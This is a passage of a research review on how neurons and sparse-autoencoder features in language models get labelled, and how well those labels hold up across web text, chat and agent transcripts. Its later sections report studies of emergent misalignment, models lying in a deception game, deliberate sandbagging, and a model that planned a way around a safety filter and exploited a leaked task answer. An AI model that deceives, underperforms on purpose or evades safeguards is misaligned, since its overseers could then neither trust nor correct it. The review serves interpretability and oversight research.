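An overlap below 0.3 does not necessarily contradict the 0.73 that Karne found between the two Serbian scripts, because the two studies selected very different features. Verma and colleagues kept an SAE feature only if it was active on at least 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature for mice would fail because far fewer than 98% of sentences mention mice. A feature equally active in all languages would also fail because its entropy would be too high. These criteria therefore excluded most of the features that Karne was interested in.

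Karne's figures are also consistent with some features being tied to a script. With 22 active features per text, an overlap of 0.73 means that about three of the features active in each version are inactive in the other. If those three include the ones that mark the text as Cyrillic or Latin, both studies can be right.

Selecting the units again for each script also tends to lower the overlap. Hindi and Urdu share much of their everyday vocabulary but use different scripts, so romanization makes them look more alike. Suppose a unit is active on 18% of Hindi tokens in either script, 1% of tokens in a third language, and 1% of Urdu tokens in native script but 18% when romanized. Romanization raises the unit's entropy across the three languages from 0.39 to 0.80, so it may no longer be selected. This would lower the overlap even though the unit responds to Hindi as before.

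The romanized text is also less natural than Serbian Latin. Serbian Latin is a standard script used in books and newspapers, whereas a model's training data will rarely include Chinese or Hindi spelled the way this software spells it. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters, but their informal spellings differ from the software's output. Romanized Chinese also loses information because many different characters have the same spelling.

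*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) reports support for both views from a study of Hindi and Arabic in their native and romanized forms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could barely distinguish the two scripts in early layers but separated them almost perfectly in later ones. Adding a single direction to the model's activations could switch its output from one script to the other while largely preserving the meaning, so the model seems to store the choice of script partly separately from the content. The increase with depth matches Karne's result, where the difference between Cyrillic and Latin appeared only after layer 16 and was largest at layer 53.

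These results suggest that "Hindi" is often too broad a label for a language-associated unit, and that "Hindi in Devanagari" would be better. Someone who labelled the unit using only text in the native script couldn't notice this. The same applies to a content feature labelled only from English examples, so Karne proposes drawing the top examples from several languages.

Mixing languages can also cause problems when labels are based on the strongest activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted the entropy measure to SAEs and found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were specific to one of 15 languages. Automatic labels for these features had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. They attribute the low recall to top examples that come from one or a few languages, so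 the labels leave out languages where the feature is weaker. One feature at layer 8 counted as specific to Japanese because it was active on Japanese tokens at least twice as often as on those of any other language. It was also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, so a label based on its strongest activations could easily be about Bulgarian instead.

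## Neurons and features found with narrow prompt sets

Andrylie and colleagues found the Japanese feature by starting with a concept, in their case a language, and searching for features that matched it. Many studies work in this order. To find the units for a fact, an error or a chain of reasoning, researchers put together a small set of prompts that involve it. Some use templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names. Others compare two sets of text, one with the concept and one without, and keep the units whose activations differ most. (Researchers found a direction for refusal in chat models this way.)

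If the two prompt sets differ in anything besides the concept, a unit that responds to that other difference can be mistaken for one that responds to the concept. The unit may also respond to the concept only under some condition that is the same in every prompt.

### A word that passes for reasoning

Suppose an SAE feature has an activation of 5 on any text that contains the word "wait" and 0 on all other text.

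| Text | Reasoning? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 is 32. Wait, 7 + 5 is 12, so it's 42. | Yes | 5 |
| If x + 3 = 10, x is 8. Wait, x is 7. | Yes | 5 |
| The museum opened in 1931. | No | 0 |
| Rain will reach the coast on Friday. | No | 0 |
| All cats are mammals and Tom is a cat, so Tom is a mammal. | Yes | 0 |
| We had to wait an hour for the bus. | No | 5 |

On the first four texts alone, the feature separates reasoning from other text perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A true reasoning feature that missed one of the two calculations would score 0.75, so the search would select the word detector.

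The last two texts reveal the mistake because the feature misclassifies both. In a collection with equal numbers of all four kinds of text (reasoning or not, with or without "wait"), the feature's AUROC would be 0.5. Adding thousands of texts like the first four would not reveal the mistake. None of the texts here can show whether a feature works only in English, because they are all in English.

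### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used templates to find the MLP neurons with which BERT-base expresses particular facts. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. The templates came from ParaRel, a collection that has several for each relation, such as "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]" for membership. The researchers filled in the subject, left the answer blank and had BERT predict the missing word. The 34 relations, with about nine templates each, gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

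For every prompt, they scored each neuron by its effect on the right answer:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is the derivative of P. The integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the change in probability when the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.15.

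For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons that recurred in at least about 70% of the prompts for the same fact, adjusting this percentage for each relation. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. They concluded that these neurons express the fact.

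The 70% rule is a sensible way to filter out neurons that respond to the wording of one template, but it can't remove neurons that respond to something all the templates share. Every prompt about Ireland's capital has the same answer, so a neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" would pass, even though it might also promote that word in sentences about James Joyce.

Dai and colleagues also checked the neurons on other text. They collected web passages that contained both the subject and the answer, hid the answer, and measured an average activation of 0.485. In passages collected using the subject alone, they hid a random word, and the average was 0.019. This gap is large, but BERT also has to predict different things in the two sets. The hidden text is a specific answer, often a name, in the first set and can be any kind of word in the second, so neurons that help to predict names in general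 would also produce a gap.

The individual examples are better evidence. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city, and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination, although the hidden word was "Dublin" in both.

### Why templates and ordinary text can disagree

Also in April 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the apparent meanings of BERT's neurons changed from corpus to corpus. Their result seems at first to suggest that stable, specific roles like those the other paper appeared to find are mostly an illusion.

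One reasonable defense of knowledge neurons is that templates isolate a relation that other corpora mix with much else. A sentence from a novel also has a subject, a tone and a form, so any relation it expresses may have little influence on whether it is among the sentences that activate a neuron most. The two studies also examined different kinds of neurons. Dai and colleagues searched the 36,864 neurons inside BERT's MLP blocks and kept about four per fact, whereas the other study used coordinates of a layer's output. Knowledge neurons could therefore be among the few that follow a concept across datasets.

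But the reply supports a narrower claim than the name "knowledge neuron" suggests. The templates show that a neuron helps BERT name Ireland's capital, but not what else it does, because the search doesn't cover the neuron's strongest activations in ordinary text. Ranking sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and novels by how strongly they activate these neurons would show whether the capital relation is their main role or one of several.

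### Later tests of knowledge neurons

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. The prompts paired a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those" in 1,000 different sentences. The search found one BERT neuron for singular words and another for plural words. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those".

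Setting the plural neuron to zero also made BERT less likely to predict other plural words, such as "both" and "several", so its role was not limited to the words used to find it. But it also made BERT less likely to predict "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but is grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The four original words could not distinguish these explanations, because each one usually occurs with the same nouns that grammar requires.

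A model might well have some neurons for facts and others for grammar, so finding both does not refute the original claim. But it suggests that the label "knowledge" reflects the choice of prompts as much as what the neurons do.

Another test is to change the wording of a fact. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) searched for neurons separately for each wording and calculated a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for at least two wordings divided by the number found for at least one. If three wordings yield neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, only neuron 3 recurs, so the score is 1/8.

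In Llama 3 8B, 77% of the facts fell below the researchers' threshold with all three search methods, and the average score for such facts was about 0.03. In GPT-2 the share was 42%. These percentages depend on the choice of threshold, and noise in the neuron scores would also reduce the overlap, so the results of erasing facts are more informative. Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero and measured how well this removed the fact. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on other wordings. For the consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

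So most of these neurons are specific to a question rather than a fact. The 70% rule in the BERT study would discard many of them, but it would probably leave few or no neurons for most facts in Llama 3 8B.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found that the same eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small ranked among the 20 most important for at least 16 of 20 prompts about different facts. Neurons that matter equally for Paris, Berlin and Jupiter are unlikely to store a fact about any one of them. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average.

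This was a single layer of a small model, and BERT's knowledge neurons overlapped very little between relations, which suggests that they were more specific. Still, a search that uses prompts about only one fact can't distinguish a neuron for that fact from a neuron that BERT or GPT-2 uses to fill in any blank.

### What an average over templates can hide

Even a proper causal test can mislead if it reports only an average over the prompts. The post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for working out who receives something when tested causally on a whole prompt set. In a typical prompt for this task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". But the feature was active only when the names came in this order, not when the prompt began "When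 Mary and John".

Suppose removing the feature lowers the model's preference for the right name by 2 in the first order and by 0 in the second.

| Share of prompts that begin "When John and Mary" | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.2 |

The correct label would mention the order of the names, but all three averages are positive, and each would seem to support the label "finds the recipient". The size of the average depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind the researcher wrote.

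Some individual effects can go in the opposite direction from the average. The post's second example is steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly as the steering became stronger, but for a significant fraction of the questions the probability fell. For example, if the probability rises by 0.3 on 70% of the questions and falls by 0.2 on the rest, the average still rises by 0.15.

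The knowledge neuron study partly avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues plotted the 29% drop separately for each relation and found a consistent decrease, so a few relations can't account for all of it, although a few templates within each relation still could. When researchers check many possible subgroups, some will show no effect by chance, so it is safer to choose the subgroups in advance for a good reason, as one could with the order of the names.

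### Features for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) investigated SAE features that researchers had linked to reasoning because they were more active on worked reasoning than on other text. For their own version of the search, they took reasoning text from two collections of written-out solutions, one for hard mathematics problems and the other for general questions, and comparison text from the Pile. They cut 1,000 texts from each source into 64-token pieces and recorded each feature's highest activation on each piece.

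They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and selected the top 100. In the main experiments, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection. The features therefore separated the two kinds of text fairly well but far from perfectly.

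To test whether words alone could explain this, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary text, at the start, scattered throughout, or in place of existing words. They also inserted two- and three-token sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually preceded them. They classified each feature by the largest effect any insertion had on its activation.

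The main experiments covered seven model-layer combinations and two reasoning collections, for a total of 1,400 selected features (some may appear twice).

| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's d | Share of all selected features | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23% to 66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6% to 16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14% to 25% |
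| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10% to 55% |

Across all 22 experiments, including those on additional models, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. These figures include small effects, which are weak evidence that a feature only detects words, because a feature that responds to reasoning might also become slightly more active at "therefore". Large effects are stronger evidence, and the average effect of inserting a few words, between 0.52 and 1.47, was about as large as the original difference between reasoning and ordinary text.

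The comparison text probably contributed to the result. Mathematics solutions differ from the Pile in subject, format and tone as well as in reasoning, so the search could have picked up any of these differences. Comparing worked solutions with direct answers to the same questions, which is closer to what some earlier studies did, would at least keep the subject constant. Words such as "wait" and "let" would still appear mostly in the solutions.

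Ma and colleagues then used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini guessed what pattern the feature detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its highest level on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of a strongly activating solution that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to below 5% of that level. Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

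This is a demanding test, and a determined search might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Applying it to features with simple, well-established labels would show how many of those pass. The result also concerns only single features, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reasoning could be spread across many features, or that one feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of the reasoning.

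They also suggest why an SAE might favor such phrases. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning has two parts of equal size. One is a fixed cue, such as "wait", with a value of 1 along a single direction. The other varies with the content and is spread over 100 directions, with a typical value of 0.1 in each. A common penalty on active features shrinks every value by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a value of 0.7. Each of the other values remains nonzero only if it is more than three times its typical size. If the values follow a normal distribution, this happens about 0.27% of the time, so on average fewer than one of the 100 remains nonzero.

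The calculation assumes that the dictionary contains exactly these directions. A real SAE could learn other directions that represent common kinds of reasoning more efficiently, so the calculation shows how the problem could arise, but not how often it does.

### Neurons for hallucination

Some searches compare texts that are much more alike. Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination, which here means a confident wrong answer. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, mainly on the words of the answer, and trained a linear classifier to recognize the wrong answers. A penalty made the classifier rely on fewer than one neuron in 1,000.

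Both sets contain trivia questions with short answers, so subject and style are much better controlled than in the reasoning comparison. But the questions still differ. A model probably fails most consistently on obscure people and places, so a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could separate the two sets even if it doesn't respond to wrongness itself.

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on biomedical questions, where their accuracy was 66% to 76%, compared with 53% to 67% for classifiers that used random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, accuracy was 72% to 97% for five of the six models and 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than with random neurons. A classifier that only detected unfamiliar names could do well on both tests. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would be more informative, but the training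 data excluded every question that a model got right only some of the time.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeats a slightly modified version of the search on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions: the original trivia, biomedical questions and general questions from the web. The last column of the table gives the average Jaccard overlap from the study's five resamples of each set.

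| Questions | Neurons selected | AUROC on new questions | Overlap between resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Biomedical | 8 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Web | 4 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The trivia and biomedical sets had four neurons in common, the trivia and web sets had one, and the biomedical and web sets had none. Much of this disagreement may come from an unstable search rather than from each kind of question having its own hallucination neurons. The overlap between the trivia and biomedical sets was 0.29, and even resampling the trivia questions alone gave an overlap of only 0.47.

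Correlation between neurons is a likely cause of the instability. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier did not select. When two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and small changes in the data can determine which one it uses.

Although the two searches selected no neurons in common, the classifier trained on web questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical questions. The classifier trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of 0.65 on the web questions. The model seems to have a signal related to wrong answers that is partly shared across these question sets and can be read from many different groups of neurons.

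In the later study, switching off nine neurons selected on trivia lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, although the name "hallucination neuron" suggests that accuracy should rise. The drop is less surprising given that the study's modified search kept every neuron the classifier used, including any that predicted correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those that predicted wrong ones. When Gao and colleagues amplified their neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, go along with a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons represent a broader tendency to comply, so prompts about other behavior led them to a different label from the one the trivia questions had suggested.

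Transfer was much worse between tasks with less in common. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on new examples of the same task and 0.563 on a different task. They infer that different areas of knowledge have different hallucination neurons.

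However, the tasks differ in format as well as in knowledge. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination. Suppose a model's mistakes on one yes-or-no task are mostly "yes" answers and its mistakes on another are mostly "no" answers. A neuron that only tracks the answer "yes" would predict mistakes on the first task and correct answers on the second, so its AUROC on the second would be below 0.5.

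Some of the results were in fact far below 0.5. The lowest was 0.21, for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral judgment. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such cases as interference between the mechanisms for different areas, but a difference in which answers tend to be wrong could explain them too. (Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.)

The main exception to the poor transfer was between law and science, averaging 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects involve structured logical reasoning. Both tests are also multiple choice, which may be the simpler explanation. Trying the classifier trained on the science test on legal questions that require a written answer would help separate these explanations, since it should still work if the transfer depends on reasoning.

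## The same features read on web text, chat and agent transcripts

The studies of hallucination neurons selected new neurons for each kind of question, so the units and the text changed together. The text's effect is easier to see when the unit stays the same, as neuron 221 did in the BERT study. OpenAI researchers read the same SAE features from GPT-4o first in web text and then in chatbot conversations.

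### How OpenAI chose the features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find out why such narrow training has broad effects, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model's middle-layer activations on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers.

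They numbered the features by how much their average activation rose, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase. From the top 1,000, they kept the ten that most increased misalignment when used for steering.

To label these ten, they read the top examples in WebText, a collection of web pages, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The SAE had been trained on different text. They used the same SAE for both datasets, but for feature 10, at least, the web examples show the base model's activations and the chat examples show the chat model's. Some of the difference between the two sets of examples could therefore come from chat training. Running the web pages through the chat model as well would show how much.

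### The toxic persona feature

In WebText, feature 10 is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Published examples include a record of German airmen joking about their wartime attacks and an article about an award for sexist remarks. In the chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules), the answers to them, and passages that users had called offensive. In one jailbreak, the user asks the assistant to play a career counselor who disregards ethics and the law.

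A researcher who had only the web pages might have labelled the feature "quotes from immoral people" and not expected it to affect a chatbot's answers about health. A researcher who had only the chat data might have labelled it "jailbreaks", which sounds useful for filtering users' prompts but not for studying how fine-tuning changes a model. Wang and colleagues chose "toxic persona" instead. They think the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits, because the web pages quote the same type of character that users ask the assistant to become in the jailbreaks.

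"Offensive language" would also describe most of the top examples, so they don't establish this by themselves. A separate test on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones is better evidence. A language model judged which jailbreaks both told the assistant to adopt a transgressive persona and described that persona in detail. The feature's highest activation in a prompt separated those jailbreaks from the harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from the other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. If the feature responded equally to every attempt to break the rules, the second figure would be about 0.5.

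However, prompts that describe a persona in detail are probably longer than the others, and the maximum of more activations tends to be higher. The test also had no separate group of harmless personas, such as a cheerful pirate, so it doesn't show how much the feature depends on the character being toxic.

Steering provides another kind of evidence by showing how the feature affects the model's output. When Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, the model's answers sounded like those of a comically evil character. For example, its answer to a prompt offering one wish was unlimited control over people's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

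The feature was selected for its effect on misalignment, so that effect is weak support for the label. The villainous style of the answers is more informative, since the selection didn't require it. Steering with feature 10 also led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which fits a feature for a bad character better than one for bad answers in general.

### Three sarcasm features

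Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The table compares feature 10 with the three that Wang and colleagues call "sarcastic persona" features. The last column gives each feature's rank when they measured the increase on examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

| Feature | Strongest web examples | Strongest chat examples | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
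| 10 | Quotes from morally questionable characters | Jailbreaks and offensive passages | 58 |
| 31 | Reports of other people's sarcasm | Instructions to be sarcastic, and the answers | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Sarcastic prompts and role-played answers | 47 |
| 89 | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | Sarcastic prompts and answers | 73 |

On web text, the three sarcasm features look distinct, and each seems to belong to a genre. In chat, according to Wang and colleagues, all three are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. A researcher with only the chat data would probably have given all three the same label, and could not have learned from the web text alone that they were related to how an assistant behaves.

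The single chat label would have hidden differences between the three features. Their directions are more alike than those of random features, but not identical. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features 31 and 55, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a different feature, for understatement. Feature 55 also had the strongest influence on how often the model gave satirical or absurd answers.

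The published chat examples are also less uniform than the summary suggests. In one example for feature 89, the assistant must give the opposite of a good answer as part of a game, so it describes a bad password. Another describes the worst way to do something. Both are closer to the feature's web label, bad advice, than to a sarcastic assistant. Feature 31's examples are requests for satirical articles, including one in the style of *The Onion*. With only three examples per feature, this is only weak evidence that the features remain distinct in chat. A simple check would be to remove the feature numbers from a larger set of chat examples and ask people to match each example to a web label.

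The choice of text also affects which features researchers examine. When the comparison used the fine-tuning data, the four features in the table stayed in the top 100, but two of the other six, for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative, fell out of the top 1,000. Researchers who began with that data would never have labelled those two.

### Jailbreak labels on web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, took features whose labels mostly sounded like chat and looked for them in web pages. They fine-tuned four open models on good and bad advice, ranked SAE features by the difference in activation, and picked about 30 per model whose labels seemed relevant. The labels came from Neuronpedia or, where it had none, from a GPT-5 model. The strongest feature was 16410 in Gemma 3 27B, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona".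 Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

They then ran a million web documents, divided equally among 24 topics, through the models and read the 1,000 documents with the highest average activation for each feature that had induced misalignment. For feature 16410, these were mainly about villains, often fictional. Few web pages are jailbreak prompts, so the label could not have fitted literally. "Toxic persona" fits both kinds of text, though Wang and colleagues chose that name for a feature in another company's model.

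Other jailbreak features were active on documents about getting around restrictions of any kind. The top documents for the sarcasm features covered many subjects but shared an ironic or mocking tone. For some features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents, compared with about 4% each if the documents were spread evenly over 24 topics. The sarcasm labels therefore seem to describe a way of writing rather than a subject common in one corpus.

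Some of the web text didn't fit. Only a few pages with adult content activated a given feature, but they did so strongly, partly because of the urgent "call-to-action" language of adult advertising, which has little to do with villains or jailbreaks. Vetter and colleagues describe recurring patterns without giving the share of documents that match each label, and they knew the labels as they read. Their ranking would also miss any stories about villains that leave the feature inactive.

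The steering experiments test the labels in a different way. Of the 126 features chosen across the four models, 25 made the model misaligned while its answers stayed mostly coherent. Random features from the same pool almost never did, so the labels contain information about what the features do. Still, about four in five of the chosen features did not have the effect their labels suggested.

Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 web documents raised the feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not make the models coherently misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same kind of documents caused more misalignment, in up to 10.8% of answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the assistant's role. This would also explain the difference between the web and chat examples,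 because the assistant is the villain in a jailbreak but not in a story.

### Deception features in a game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (*The Secret Agenda*, 2025) checked whether features labelled as deception are active when a model lies. They adapted the board game *Secret Hitler*, in which a hidden fascist leader tries to win an election. Each model received an invented record of the earlier rounds and was told that it was the leader. Other players then demanded to know which side it was on, and it had to write a speech in response. The rules banned lying, but nobody enforced them.

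All 38 models lied at least once. The number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 games. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the results don't show how often models lie without encouragement, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge.

They took the features from Gemma 2, using the first set of Gemma Scope SAEs. They searched the existing labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then looked at the matching features on examples of lying. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", and two similar ones, were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

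DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many examples they checked or how often each feature was active. They also don't compare the results with honest speeches in the same game. The secrecy feature might be just as active when a player truthfully reveals a secret role, in which case it would be no better at detecting lies than the inactive features.

The labels may well be right about the text they came from. A news story about a betrayal usually mentions the betrayal, whereas a lying player says only "I am a Liberal". A feature that responds to talk of deception would therefore be active on the story but not on the lie. It should also be active on the game's rules, which discuss lying at length. If the features were inactive there, the labels would be wrong even as descriptions of a topic. Reporting activations separately for the rules and the players' speech would settle this.

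Some of the lies came from transcripts of GPT-4 concealing insider trading. Gemma was only reading these lies, so its inactive features reveal nothing about GPT-4's state when it wrote them.

The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and more than 100 features from a Goodfire SAE, in a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. Turning the deception features all the way down or up did not stop the model from lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. An appendix lists a few exceptions. Turning down three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, which would be hard to predict from the label.

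DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with 149 prompts about insider trading, where SAE activations separated responses that made the trade from refusals without using labels. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". They interpret this separation as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making, but a response that places a trade contains more trading language than a refusal, so the separation may have nothing to do with ethics.

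Labels for features about mistakes are similarly ambiguous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Features labelled as programming errors, hedging and refusal were more prominent in two such models than in the original Llama 3.3 70B. These features may indicate sandbagging, but an honest model that makes or discusses mistakes might also activate them. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the team.

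### Labels that broaden and labels that fail

The toxic persona and deception features both had surprising examples on new text, but the appropriate response is different. Suppose we have 100 texts of each kind below and count how many activate two features. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feature and its web label | Kind of text | Active |
|---|---|---|
| A, "quotes from villains" | Web pages that quote villains | 80 |
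| A | Other web pages | 2 |
| A | Chat prompts that ask for a villain | 75 |
| A | Other chat prompts | 2 |
| B, "deception" | Web pages about deception | 80 |
| B | Other web pages | 2 |
| B | Game speeches that contain a lie | 3 |
| B | Honest game speeches | 3 |

Feature A's label is too narrow. "Villainous characters" would describe both the web pages and the chat prompts, and researchers could use it to predict how the feature responds to untested kinds of text, such as film scripts.

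Broadening feature B's label can't fix it, because the feature doesn't distinguish lies from honest speeches at all. "Mentions of deception" might still be a good label, but it is a narrower claim, and a feature that fits it is useless as a lie detector. The last row is essential because if the feature were active on 3 of the lies and none of the honest speeches, it would be a poor detector, but the original label might be partly right.

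Top-activating examples from the new text can reveal the first problem because they would include the villain prompts. They usually don't reveal the second, since lies that leave a feature inactive never appear among them.

### Features on agent transcripts

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Its transcripts contain commands, tool outputs and error messages, so they look different from web pages and chat. Very few published studies have examined existing SAE features on such transcripts. The two main examples are from 2026, and neither measures how often a label written from ordinary text remains correct on them.

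In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model as it learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy through tool calls. Their main dataset had 900 of the 6,400 games. They ran the transcripts through Gemma 3 27B and examined Gemma Scope 2 features on the agent's own output, so the features show how Gemma represents the text, not what was happening inside Qwen.

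The study used new labels written from the game transcripts, so it doesn't rely on labels from other text, but it doesn't test them either. Comparing each new label with the one on Neuronpedia would take little work and show how many had changed.

Even the new labels were of limited use individually. A language model tried to tell early training samples from late ones, with and without a hypothesis based on the features. The hypothesis made a significant difference for 9 of 20 single features and for 26 of 29 groups of related features. Yan, Yu and colleagues warn, based on their studies with people, that some features that seem helpful may harm human understanding.

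Other researchers train new classifiers or features on the new kind of data instead of reusing existing ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains classifiers on a model's activations during tool use to detect three kinds of deception, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains an SAE on the activations of a robot's control model. Many of that SAE's features keep one meaning in episodes it was not trained on, but those episodes are also robot data.

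A direction for calling a tool has transferred to agent transcripts without adjustment, though it is not an SAE feature. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) takes the direction, found with coding prompts, and applies it in long customer-service tasks for a telecom company. Removing the direction prevented 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it caused a call on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. Removing and adding a random direction of the same length changed 1.5% and 0.0% of these decisions, respectively. Deciding to call a tool is much the same action in both settings, which may be why this direction transfers better than one for a concept such as deception.

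The second main example is Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behavior, then monitored those features on transcripts from the model's training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers dropped the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

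That last step separates text about deception from deceptive behavior, which addresses the problem that may have affected the game study. Anthropic doesn't report how many groups were dropped, which would have helped show how often the labels were misleading. False alarms also accumulate when researchers monitor many features. If 50 independent features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 39% of those transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would trigger at least one feature.

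Some individual cases are quite convincing. In one, a safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy became active even though the text mentioned neither. In another, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. These cases show that such features can respond to what an agent does as well as what it reads. But the cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the features miss similar behavior.

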